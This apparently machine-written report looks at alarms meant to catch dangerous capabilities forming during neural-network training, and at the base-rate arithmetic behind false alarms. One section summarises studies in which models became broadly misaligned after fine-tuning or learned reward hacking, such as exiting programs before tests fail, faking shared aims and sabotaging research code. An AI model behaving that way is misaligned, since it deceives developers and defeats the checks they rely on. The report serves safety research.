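# False alarms and harmless transitions in warning signals from model training

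## What a training-time alarm is and how it can be wrong

A neural network acquires its abilities during training, a long series of small adjustments to its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes). A training-time alarm tracks some measurement of the network during training and alerts a person when the measurement changes in a specified way. It is meant to catch a dangerous ability or tendency while it is still forming. There are several candidate measurements, most of them from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

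### Training and structural transitions

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next one. The *loss* measures how badly it predicts. At each training step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of text. Developers periodically save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*. Most of what researchers know about how a model changes internally during training comes from comparing these checkpoints.

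A large model's loss, averaged over all text, falls smoothly even though individual abilities often appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives one explanation. The model may learn many abilities abruptly but at different times, so the many small drops in loss add up to a curve that looks smooth.

A *structural transition* is a comparatively rapid change in how the network computes. The standard example is the formation of *induction heads*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed this process through the training of 34 models. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the one the model is currently processing. Induction needs two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token's internal representation a record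 of the token before it. The second, the induction head proper, uses those records to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises the probability that the model predicts it again. If "Marta Quill" has appeared once in a text, the pair makes the model more likely to predict "Quill" the next time "Marta" appears. The pair also works on random tokens, which shows that it follows an algorithm rather than recalling memorised phrases.

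Olsson and colleagues found that, in models with more than one layer, these heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is perhaps 1 or 2% of a large model's run. In the same window, the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The measured benefit rises from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stays there. The loss curve shows a small bump. Most transitions are too small to leave even a bump, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no transition happened.

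The formation of induction heads is a good example of a *benign* transition, because they are useful and nobody would want to stop them from forming. A *dangerous* transition produces a capability or disposition that the developer would want to stop or at least investigate.

### Why anyone wants such an alarm

Developers hope that the internal structure behind an ability forms before the ability shows in the model's behaviour. A behavioural test covers only the checkpoint it is run on. If an ability can arrive within 1% of a training run, a clean result is weak assurance about the next checkpoint, and Olsson and colleagues give this abruptness as one reason why transitions matter for safety. A warning from the model's internals might come while the problem is still easy to fix by going back to an earlier checkpoint, changing the data and resuming training. Otherwise, the developer has to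 find the problem in the finished model and try to train it away.

There is some evidence that a model's internal structure can change before its behaviour does. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined a small language model of about 3 million parameters throughout its training. The heads that later made up its induction circuit began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs. The induction heads appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Barez and colleagues collect further cases. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure emerged before the model improved on a grammar test. Another is *grokking*, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begins to solve new ones. The circuit for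 the general solution grows gradually in between.

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, as the survey stresses. Researchers took a finished mechanism, worked out how to measure it, and then measured it in checkpoints saved earlier in training. In the induction case, too, the early cooperation between heads stood out because the researchers already knew which heads to look at. So early internal signs exist, at least sometimes, but hardly anyone has tested whether a person watching a live run could recognise them.

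### Three kinds of warning signal

A *warning signal* is a number computed from the model during training, and a change in it is taken as a sign of a transition. The three kinds described here differ mainly in how much someone must know in advance.

The most general signal is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a network's complexity. Some small changes to a trained model's parameters worsen its predictions, while others make no difference because those parameters are redundant or unused. The LLC measures roughly how many directions of change the data constrain, and in simple cases it is exactly half that number. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network in which one transition constrains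 three more parameters and the LLC rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

In a real network, many directions are only partly pinned down, so counting directions no longer works. Lau and colleagues instead use the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. The faster this volume shrinks as the tolerance is tightened, the higher the LLC. When the tolerance is already small, the LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters if the tolerance is halved. Researchers estimate the LLC by random sampling around a checkpoint, which adds errors of its own.

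The LLC does not always rise when a circuit forms, even though the circuit uses parameters that were free before. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, it fell while the first half of the induction circuit was forming, so a rule based only on rises would have missed this stage. The LLC can also stay the same while the structure changes. In the toy network, two different arrangements of the parameters have an LLC of 8.5 but different losses, so a switch from one to the other would not change the LLC.

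A second kind of signal measures how losses on different examples move together. In the preprint *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer record a model's loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps. Ordinarily these losses fluctuate more or less independently. A new ability affects many examples at once, so as it begins to form, their losses should rise and fall together, possibly before any of them has dropped much. The main summary number, the spectral heat capacity, is large when a few shared movements account for most of the variation. It takes little compute but depends heavily on the choice of examples, because an ability that none of them involves will not show up.

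The third kind measures the strength of a circuit that researchers already understand. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a random sequence of tokens, repeat it, and score each head by how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. When this score rises, the investigator knows what has formed. But someone must have worked out how the circuit operates beforehand, so investigators can't compute a score for a dangerous circuit that nobody has seen yet. The LLC and the correlated losses don't require this knowledge, but as Hoogland and colleagues note, a change still has to be interpreted.

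### Signal, rule and response

An *alarm* is a signal combined with a *rule* for when someone must look, such as "whenever the LLC moves by more than 5% between two readings". The rule also needs a *response*, such as running behavioural tests on the latest checkpoint or halting the whole run. Barez and colleagues describe a similar scheme: monitor a quantity, fix its acceptable range and the reaction to a breach in advance, intervene after a breach, and then evaluate the model again. They add that no published system does all of this at scale.

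It helps to consider the parts of an alarm separately because each can fail on its own. A rule with too tight a limit will trigger constantly however good the signal is, so "the false-alarm rate of the LLC" has no meaning unless the rule is named. The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on the response. Hundreds may be fine if each leads to ten minutes of automated testing, but even a few may be too many if each stops a large training run.

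### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that a model goes through 100 structural transitions in training, of which 10 are dangerous, and that an alarm responds to them as follows. (The numbers are invented, and the share of dangerous transitions is surely far too high.)

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous transition | 8 (hit) | 2 (miss) |
| Benign transition | 9 (false alarm) | 81 (correct silence) |

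The *base rate* is the share of transitions that are dangerous, here 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous transitions that raise an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign transitions that raise one, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of alarms raised by dangerous transitions, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. People often confuse the last two, but this alarm has a false-alarm rate of only 10% even though more than half of its alarms (9 of 17) are false.

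A hit is also of little use if it comes too late. *Lead time* is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event it warns of. If the alarm fires at step 40,000 and the dangerous behaviour first appears in tests at step 50,000, the lead time is 10,000 steps. Widely spaced checkpoints shorten the lead time, because a signal computed only at checkpoints cannot set off an alarm between them. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models. Lead time also complicates the table, because someone has to decide how long to wait for the event before counting an alarm as false.

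### One per cent of what

A false-alarm rate is meaningless without its unit. Suppose the same run has 10,000 readings of the signal and each of the 100 transitions falls on a different one, so nothing happens at the other 9,900. Someone might then claim that an alarm has "a 1% false-alarm rate" on this run.

A 1% false-alarm rate per reading means that the alarm fires on 1% of the quiet readings, or 99 times in the run. A 1% rate per transition means that it fires on about one of the 90 benign transitions. A 1% rate per run is a far stronger claim. It means that 99 out of 100 *negative runs*, those in which the event sought never happens, pass without a single alarm. With 10,000 independent readings per run, that requires a rate of about one in a million per reading. An alarm with a 1% rate per reading would fire at least once in practically every such run.

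Real readings are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. False alarms will therefore tend to cluster, and the conversion from readings to runs is only rough. The two units still differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Noise alarms and benign alarms

The rows of the table above count only transitions, so they leave out the 99 alarms at quiet readings, where there was no transition. Including these alarms brings the total to 116, of which 8 are true, and lowers precision from 47% to about 7%.

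These 99 are *noise alarms*, which fired although no structural transition had taken place. The 9 false alarms in the table are *benign alarms*, raised by changes that were real but harmless. Both are the same nuisance to the person who gets called out, but their remedies have almost nothing in common. Drawing more samples, repeating the estimate or smoothing the curve can reduce noise alarms, and a perfect instrument would eliminate all 99. The 9 benign alarms would remain, because each correctly measured a change in the model. Better measurement may even add to them, since a finer instrument also picks up smaller transitions. To get rid of benign alarms, someone has to find out what the change was.

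Aviation has a comparable distinction. The FAA (2022), the American regulator, requires designers of cockpit alerts to limit the effects of "false and nuisance alerts", and it treats unnecessary alerts separately from those caused by a fault in the alerting function.

A researcher who wants to show that a signal detects transitions will count an alarm at the formation of induction heads as a hit, but a safety team looking for danger will count it as a false alarm. Three of the four settings in which Hennick and Corlouer tested their signal are harmless in this way: induction heads, grokking and deep linear networks (simplified networks that theorists use because the mathematics is tractable). Only the fourth, *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, is something a developer would want to stop. Results like these are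 evidence about misses and perhaps about noise, but they provide very little evidence about how often a working alarm would alert people needlessly.

It can be hard to tell which kind of false alarm has occurred. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of their language model into five stages. They found a matching change in structure or behaviour for the first four, but nothing significant for the fifth. Their other measurements may have missed a real change, or there may have been none.

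The line between benign and dangerous transitions is not always sharp. The same researchers trained a second small model to fit straight-line relationships from examples, and its LLC fell markedly late in training. During that fall, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Most developers would probably consider this change benign, but one who planned to use the model on extreme inputs would have wanted a warning.

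## How many transitions a large model passes through

The number of benign alarms depends on how often a model changes structure while it trains. Experiments on small models suggest that these changes happen much more often than the loss curve shows, but they provide no reliable way to extrapolate to a model thousands of times larger.

### How abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a training run lasts 100,000 steps and the model learns all of its abilities abruptly, at evenly spaced times. Each ability lowers the loss by the same amount, following an S-shaped curve (a *sigmoid*) that takes 1,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of the way down. The table gives the steepness of the total loss curve in the middle of the run, as a multiple of its average steepness.

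| Number of abilities | Interval between them | Steepness of the total curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 steps | between almost 0 and 11 times the average |
| 100 | 1,000 steps | between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average |
| 200 | 500 steps | within 0.5% of the average |

With 10 abilities, the total loss falls in steps that are easy to count. With 200, about two drops are under way at any moment, and the total is so close to a straight line that ordinary training noise would hide the remaining steps. A model with 20,000 abilities would produce an equally smooth curve. Once the drops overlap, you can tell almost nothing about how many there are from the shape of the total. Real abilities differ in size and appear at irregular times, so an unusually large one can still stand out, as induction heads do.

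The S-shape arises when an ability needs two components that are useless without each other, such as the two heads of the induction circuit. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the components, and let the loss be ½(1 − *ab*)², so that the task is solved when *ab* = 1. Gradient descent increases *a* at the rate *b*(1 − *ab*) and *b* at the rate *a*(1 − *ab*). If the two start out equal, their product *u* = *ab* grows at the rate 2*u*(1 − *u*), which is the equation of a sigmoid. Growth is slow at first because improving one component achieves little while the other is missing, and slow again at the end because little is left to learn. Starting from *u* = 0.001, the product takes slightly longer to reach 0.1 than to go from 0.1 to 0.9. A smaller starting value delays the rise without making it slower.

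### Knowledge in discrete pieces

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. They propose that a network learns in indivisible pieces, or *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks. The theory assumes that the *k*-th most useful piece matters for a share of examples proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and that the network learns the most useful pieces first. Adding up the pieces still missing after *n* have been learned gives a remaining loss proportional to 1/*n*^α. In this theory, sudden events alone produce the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe.

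If the theory is right, transitions become more numerous and smaller as a model improves. Halving the remaining loss requires learning 2^(1/α) times as many pieces of knowledge, which is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 times as many if α is 0.1. The theory is therefore a reason to expect many transitions, but it can't predict how many, because the number depends heavily on α, which has to be estimated, and on the assumption that all knowledge comes in pieces.

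Michaud and colleagues looked for sudden improvements on individual tokens as models grew, and found that many tokens depend on several skills at once. The loss on such a token falls in several stages, which can blur into a gradual decline, so looking at tokens one by one is not enough to separate the transitions.

### Separating the changes

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address this difficulty by looking for groups of tokens whose losses change in the same way, and only then asking what the tokens in a group have in common. Researchers usually start with a skill and look for a sudden improvement in it. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits the loss by token and by the direction in which the model's parameters are moving.

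A model with 9 million parameters can in principle move in 9 million independent directions, but earlier research had found that most movement in training takes place within a much smaller set. At regular points in training, the researchers choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). They make each new direction perpendicular to those already chosen, so that no movement counts twice. In some sharply curved directions, training bounces back and forth without making progress, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rises between the first checkpoint and the last.

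The next step is to divide the loss among these directions. Between two checkpoints, the parameters move a certain distance along each direction. For a given token and a given direction, POLCA computes

change in loss ≈ (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved) + (correction for curvature).

If the slope is −0.5 and the parameters move 0.02 units, the method attributes a 0.01 drop in the token's loss to that direction. The curvature correction is needed in principle because the researchers chose sharply curved directions, but it was small in practice. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives a curve for each pair of token and direction, which shows how much the token's loss has changed so far because of movement in that direction.

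Finally, the researchers cluster the curves separately for each direction, so a token that depends on several skills can belong to several clusters. For each direction, they drop the tokens it did not help, then run a standard algorithm that groups curves of similar shape and sets aside those that fit no group.

### The arithmetic model

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a problem where they knew which skills to expect. They trained a three-layer model with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model must learn to produce each of the four digits of the sum and to carry a 1 when the previous column adds up to more than 9.

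When the researchers clustered tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the digits separated fairly well but carrying did not. In the cluster with the most carries, 51% of the tokens involved one. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries. An older method, which splits the loss by individual parameters instead of by chosen directions, reached 79%. So the model had learned a distinct skill that could not be recognised from the ordinary loss, even token by token.

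The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. The researchers counted a cluster as containing a *hidden breakthrough* if its tokens had their breakthroughs, on average, after that point. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters contained one, compared with 1.9% of clusters from the older method and none of those based on the ordinary loss. An engineer watching only the average loss would have had no reason to look at the model after step 1,000.

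The researchers' method finds a breakthrough in every curve, even one that bends only slightly, so 35.5% is not the share of clusters with an abrupt change. The method dates the breakthrough to the point where the slope changes most between the 100 steps before and the 100 steps after. Applied to a falling loss, the formula as printed also picks the point where the fall levels off most sharply, which dates the breakthrough somewhat late. The comparison with ordinary loss is a little unfair too, since clusters based on it will naturally have their largest changes before the average flattens. The result is good evidence that learning continued in particular directions while the loss curve was flat, but weaker evidence that this learning was sudden.

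The number of clusters may differ from the number of transitions. One new circuit may affect tokens in several directions and so appear as several clusters, while two circuits that form together may appear as one cluster.

### The English model

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Nobody has a complete list of the skills such a model should learn, so Kangaslahti and colleagues checked whether the clusters made grammatical sense. They tagged words by part of speech and called a cluster's label simple if one or two tags described at least 70% of the cluster. They started with 30 directions and discarded 4 along which the average loss rose. They found at least one cluster with a simple label in 22 of the remaining 26 directions.

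In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and a second contained similar-looking phrases with a different function, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these two clusters fell, the loss on the other tended to rise by a smaller amount. This suggests that the model was learning to tell the two constructions apart, and that progress on one briefly made it worse at the other.

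The figure of 22 out of 26 measures how interpretable the directions are, not how many transitions the model went through. The researchers report that only some of the clusters show apparent breakthroughs. Their decision to begin with 30 directions also limits the total, and a larger number would presumably have turned up more clusters. They acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts.

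Still, this model was tiny by current standards, and a fairly simple search found many grammatical skills, such as the use of prepositions and commas, developing at different times. None of them is dangerous, but if an alarm had fired at each one, an investigator would have spent the entire run checking them.

Counting transitions this way in a large model would take a lot of computation, because the method involves finding the sharply curved directions and computing losses frequently during training. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers computed losses every 20 training steps. They expect that directions that are easier to compute would work nearly as well, but they warn that fewer checkpoints would leave less signal for the clustering. A study of a frontier model with widely spaced checkpoints might therefore find fewer transitions because it would miss more of them.

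### Whether a detector would fire all the time

Researchers had already been arguing about the number of transitions for some time. Timaeus, a research organisation announced in 2023, hoped that detecting, locating and understanding transitions could lead to tools that prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing. It said the strongest critique of this plan was that nobody knew how common transitions were or whether they were a good target for safety work.

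A commenter on the announcement thought only the third ability, understanding transitions, sounded useful, because a system that merely detected or located them would be "firing all the time". Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the research programme, replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model goes through. If there are many, he expected them to range widely in size. Researchers would find the largest first, because these change how the whole network computes. Finding smaller ones would take more sophisticated tools and more computation, so he did not expect anyone to be "swamped" by them.

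His example of a large transition was the formation of induction heads. For small ones, he gave changes in how a network packs several features into the same few dimensions, which researchers had observed as transitions in toy models. He thought the same thing probably happens in large models, where each change would be tiny relative to the whole.

Later experiments support Murfet's point that a coarse signal does not have to fire constantly, but they also suggest that the commenter's worry is realistic for finer signals. An alarm based on the LLC curve of Hoogland and colleagues, which has five stages, would have fired only a handful of times. Applying POLCA to another small model revealed interpretable changes in most of the directions examined. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that the number of alarms depends heavily on how fine the signal is.

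A developer may need to detect small transitions, because a dangerous transition may not be large. A tendency to sabotage code in one rare situation, for example, could depend on a very small circuit. If developers rely on small transitions being hard to see, they avoid many benign alarms but also miss dangerous transitions of the same size. Ranking alarms by size would have the same weakness.

Murfet recognised this problem in the same reply. He wrote that the approach might fail if there is a gap in size between a few large transitions that are easy to find and many very small ones, and if all the transitions that matter for safety are small. The POLCA results neither confirm nor rule out such a gap. They show that some changes do not show up in the loss but can be detected by other means, which is encouraging for detection but makes frequent alarms more likely.

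### Whether the important changes happen in steps at all

A sceptical commenter on Järviniemi's post *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), which introduces the mathematical theory behind the LLC, raised a more radical objection. The commenter expected a model to learn its most important behaviours diffusely, across a large fraction of its parameters. This learning might not resemble a transition at all, or it might consist of a huge number of tiny transitions that average out into something messier. In either case, there would be no distinct change to trigger an alarm.

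The commenter also argued that known transitions are not very sudden, because they seemed to occupy more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to every doubling of the number of steps. Induction heads are consistent with this even though they form within 1 or 2% of a run, because their window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is a full doubling. A run of 100,000 steps contains between 16 and 17 doublings, so each doubling is about 6% of the logarithmic scale.

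If transitions generally take about one doubling of training steps, early ones will look more abrupt than late ones. A transition that began halfway through a run would last until the end. Many such transitions would overlap, and a rule that looks for jumps between neighbouring checkpoints would miss them. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, thinking that most transitions take relatively few steps. Evidence from one kind of circuit early in training can't settle how long transitions generally take.

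POLCA provides some indirect evidence on how diffuse learning is. In the English model, the researchers dropped an average of 6,656 of 12,600 tokens per direction because movement in that direction had not helped with them. A typical direction therefore helped with about half of the tokens, yet learning was separable enough for clear grammatical groups to emerge. This looks like something between a sequence of separate steps and complete diffuseness. The evidence concerns grammar, however, and a disposition such as dishonesty could develop quite differently.

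In February 2024, Timaeus expected that enough of the important structure in models forms in discrete stages for its research approach to be viable, though it did not predict that all structure does. An alarm has a stricter requirement, because the particular structures a developer fears must be among those that form in stages.

### Whether these are phase transitions

Much of this literature calls abrupt changes in training *phase transitions*, a term from physics. Water freezes because a different arrangement of its molecules becomes more stable below a certain temperature. Another commenter on the Timaeus announcement doubted that anyone had shown anything comparable in neural networks beyond toy examples. An S-shaped loss curve is easy to observe, but it can arise simply because an ability needs several components, as in the calculation with *a* and *b* above.

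The same explanation fits the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. At first, such a model makes little use of word order and learns which token tends to follow which. Once it can represent positions, it can learn common phrases of a few words. It can build induction heads after it has a head that attends to the previous token. Each stage begins when the model has learned what that stage requires, which explains why there are stages without a deeper theory.

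Murfet replied by separating two meanings of the term. In a *dynamical* transition, training stays for a while near one critical point, a setting of the parameters where the slope of the loss is zero, and then moves under the influence of another. In the calculation with two components, for example, training slowly leaves a critical point where both components are zero and ends at another where the task is solved. He agreed that toy cases of this kind are dynamical transitions.

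A *Bayesian* transition is closer to the physicist's notion. It concerns all the parameter settings that are plausible given the data, rather than the path of one training run. When the amount of data passes a critical point, the most plausible settings shift suddenly from one region to another. In Murfet's account, a Bayesian transition can underlie a move to a region of lower loss if the new region has a higher LLC, because the simpler region is more plausible when there is little data and the more accurate region is more plausible when there is more. He said that researchers had not yet established such transitions in networks larger than toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

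A harmful circuit is equally harmful whether it forms through a phase transition or when the last of its components develops, so the name makes little difference for a training alarm. But the dispute does affect how much to trust the LLC. There would be a theoretical reason to expect the LLC to respond if every important change had a Bayesian transition behind it, but if many changes are simply several components coming together, researchers must test case by case whether it responds.

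### What is known about dangerous transitions

Estimating a base rate also requires knowing how many of the transitions are dangerous. The clearest examples of dangerous ones come from experiments in which researchers deliberately produced bad behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user was not told about. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data.) Afterwards, the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate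 reason, such as a class on computer security.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) examines how this effect develops. The researchers fine-tuned models through a very small added component that can write in only one direction. This direction changed sharply during a short part of the training, and they found a corresponding shift in the model's behaviour. This is the best evidence here against the idea that bad dispositions must form diffusely. However, forcing the learning into a single direction had already ruled out most ways it could have been diffuse.

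Other work concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might make the program exit before the tests can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from the company's real training process. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply at the same time. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage research code, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

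This is closer to a dangerous transition that might happen by accident, since the tasks were genuine and the harmful behaviour was a by-product. But the researchers had first taught the model about the available cheats and chosen tasks where those cheats worked. Their results show that such a transition can occur under those conditions, but not how often it would occur in a run where nobody had arranged them.

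Experiments of this kind resemble studies in which scientists deliberately infect laboratory animals. Such studies are a good way to learn what a disease looks like and whether a test can detect it, but not how common it is outside the laboratory. Estimating how often dangerous transitions occur naturally would require examining ordinary training runs that weren't selected for having them.

The two bodies of evidence also concern different parts of training. The count of small, harmless changes comes from models learning arithmetic or English from scratch, whereas the dangerous examples come from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Dividing the number of dangerous examples by the number of harmless changes would therefore not give a meaningful base rate. Dangerous transitions could be extremely rare while a model learns from scratch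 and much less rare in later training, and a single figure for the whole run would then be misleading for both phases.

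## Why most alarms will be false

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous transitions, but we can calculate what each possible rate would imply. If dangerous transitions are rare, even a good alarm will be wrong most of the times it fires. For example, a large model may pass through several thousand benign transitions and only a handful of dangerous ones. An alarm that caught every dangerous transition but also fired on 1% of the benign ones would then produce more false alarms than true ones.

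### Prior odds and posterior odds

Suppose that a training run contains *D* dangerous transitions and *B* benign ones, and that an alarm has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f* per benign transition. On average, it will fire on *dD* dangerous transitions and *fB* benign ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

true alarms / false alarms = (*D*/*B*) × (*d*/*f*).

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. *D*/*B* is the *prior odds*, the odds that a transition is dangerous before anyone knows whether the alarm fired. *d*/*f* is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more likely the alarm is to fire on a dangerous transition than on a benign one. Their product is the *posterior odds*, the odds that a transition is dangerous given that the alarm fired. Posterior odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a precision of *o*/(1 + *o*). In the earlier example with 100 transitions, the prior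 odds were 10 to 90 and the likelihood ratio was 8, so the posterior odds were 8 to 9 and the precision was 47%.

People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to look at the detection rate and forget the prior odds, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Matthews (2025) illustrates it with breast-cancer screening, where about 0.5% of the women screened have cancer. If the test detects 85% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, a woman who tests positive has only about a 4% chance of having cancer, because the prior odds are 1 to 199 and the likelihood ratio is 8.5. Someone who forgets the prior odds might put her chance at 85%.

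### Ten thousand transitions

In an example with invented numbers, a model goes through 10,000 transitions in training, 3 of them dangerous. An alarm detects 90% of dangerous transitions and fires on 1% of benign ones. It will fire on about 100 of the 9,997 benign transitions and, on average, 2.7 of the dangerous ones. Its precision is 2.7 out of 102.7, or about 2.6%, so an investigator would have to check about 38 alarms for each true one.

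Better detection barely helps, because an alarm that caught all three dangerous transitions would still have a precision of only 2.9%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 2.7 in 9,997, or about 0.03%, 37 times lower than before. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the detection rate held at 90%.

| Dangerous transitions in 10,000 | Precision with 1% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
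| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9% | 8% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 8% | 47% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 48% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 10% |

An alarm with 2.6% precision can still be useful. Someone who investigates only the alarms looks at about 103 transitions instead of 10,000 and still expects to find 2.7 of the 3 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if each investigation takes little work and missing a dangerous transition would do serious harm.

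The likelihood ratio of 90 in this example is much higher than researchers have measured for related tasks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of attacks that take control of a language model acting on a user's behalf. One detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. But if 2% of cases were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

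*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, shows that most alarms can be false even when the detection rate is high. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of those flagged by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be faulty. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations, but flagged so many sound ones that their precision was below 3%. False alarms can remain a problem even at a much higher base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. None of the models it evaluated reached 70% precision while catching at least three quarters of these cases.

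### The same problem in computer security

Computer security researchers have faced this problem for decades. An *intrusion detection system* searches a network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson worked out how reliable such a system would have to be at a small site with a few dozen workstations. He assumed that the site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000. He also assumed that one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be true, and he suspected that people would stop trusting the system even at that rate.

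With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces this share only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even with perfect detection. At that rate, for example, a system that examines the records in blocks of 10 would judge 100,000 blocks each day and raise about 100 false alarms and at most two true ones.

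Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits an intrusion detection system. He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. Comparing it with the number of harmless events makes almost any system look good.

He then compared his requirement with published test results. The two main kinds of intrusion detection are *anomaly detection*, which flags whatever is unusual, and *signature detection*, which looks for patterns that experts have specified in advance. All the anomaly detectors in his comparison had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the requirement, but detection rates in that test fell sharply for previously unknown types of attack.

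Among training signals, the LLC is more like an anomaly detector and a score for a known circuit is more like a signature, so we would expect fewer false alarms from the circuit score. But we can't use the analogy to estimate actual rates, because a neural network in training is not much like a computer network.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a subjective estimate and that his model covered only one kind of intrusion. He also said that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as proving they could. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, questioned whether attacks are rare. On one day, 138 remote computers made about 8 million attempts to connect to machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. These were *scans*, which probe a network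 for machines that respond. If scans count as attacks, attacks are common and precision is no longer a problem, but this definition doesn't help a security officer who wants to hear about break-ins.

Two decades after Axelsson's paper, Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false-alarm rates had improved by a factor of ten at best, while data volumes had grown faster. Erbacher considered a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which data travel. If an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, the site needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This figure treats each flagged packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher notes that analysing whole sessions is less problematic. But grouping packets into sessions would still have to reduce the number of alerts by a factor of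 thousands to make the workload manageable.

Erbacher also found that researchers use "false-alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, as in this report. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, and some papers even give the formula for the share of attacks missed. For the alarm in the running example, these three figures are 1%, 97% and 10%. He rejects overall accuracy as a measure too, because harmless events dominate it. The alarm in the example classifies about 99% of transitions correctly, but an alarm that never fired would classify about 99.97% correctly.

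### When the base rate is unknown

Axelsson could at least draw on experience of how often people attack computers, but nobody has comparable experience of dangerous transitions, because researchers deliberately caused the best-documented ones.

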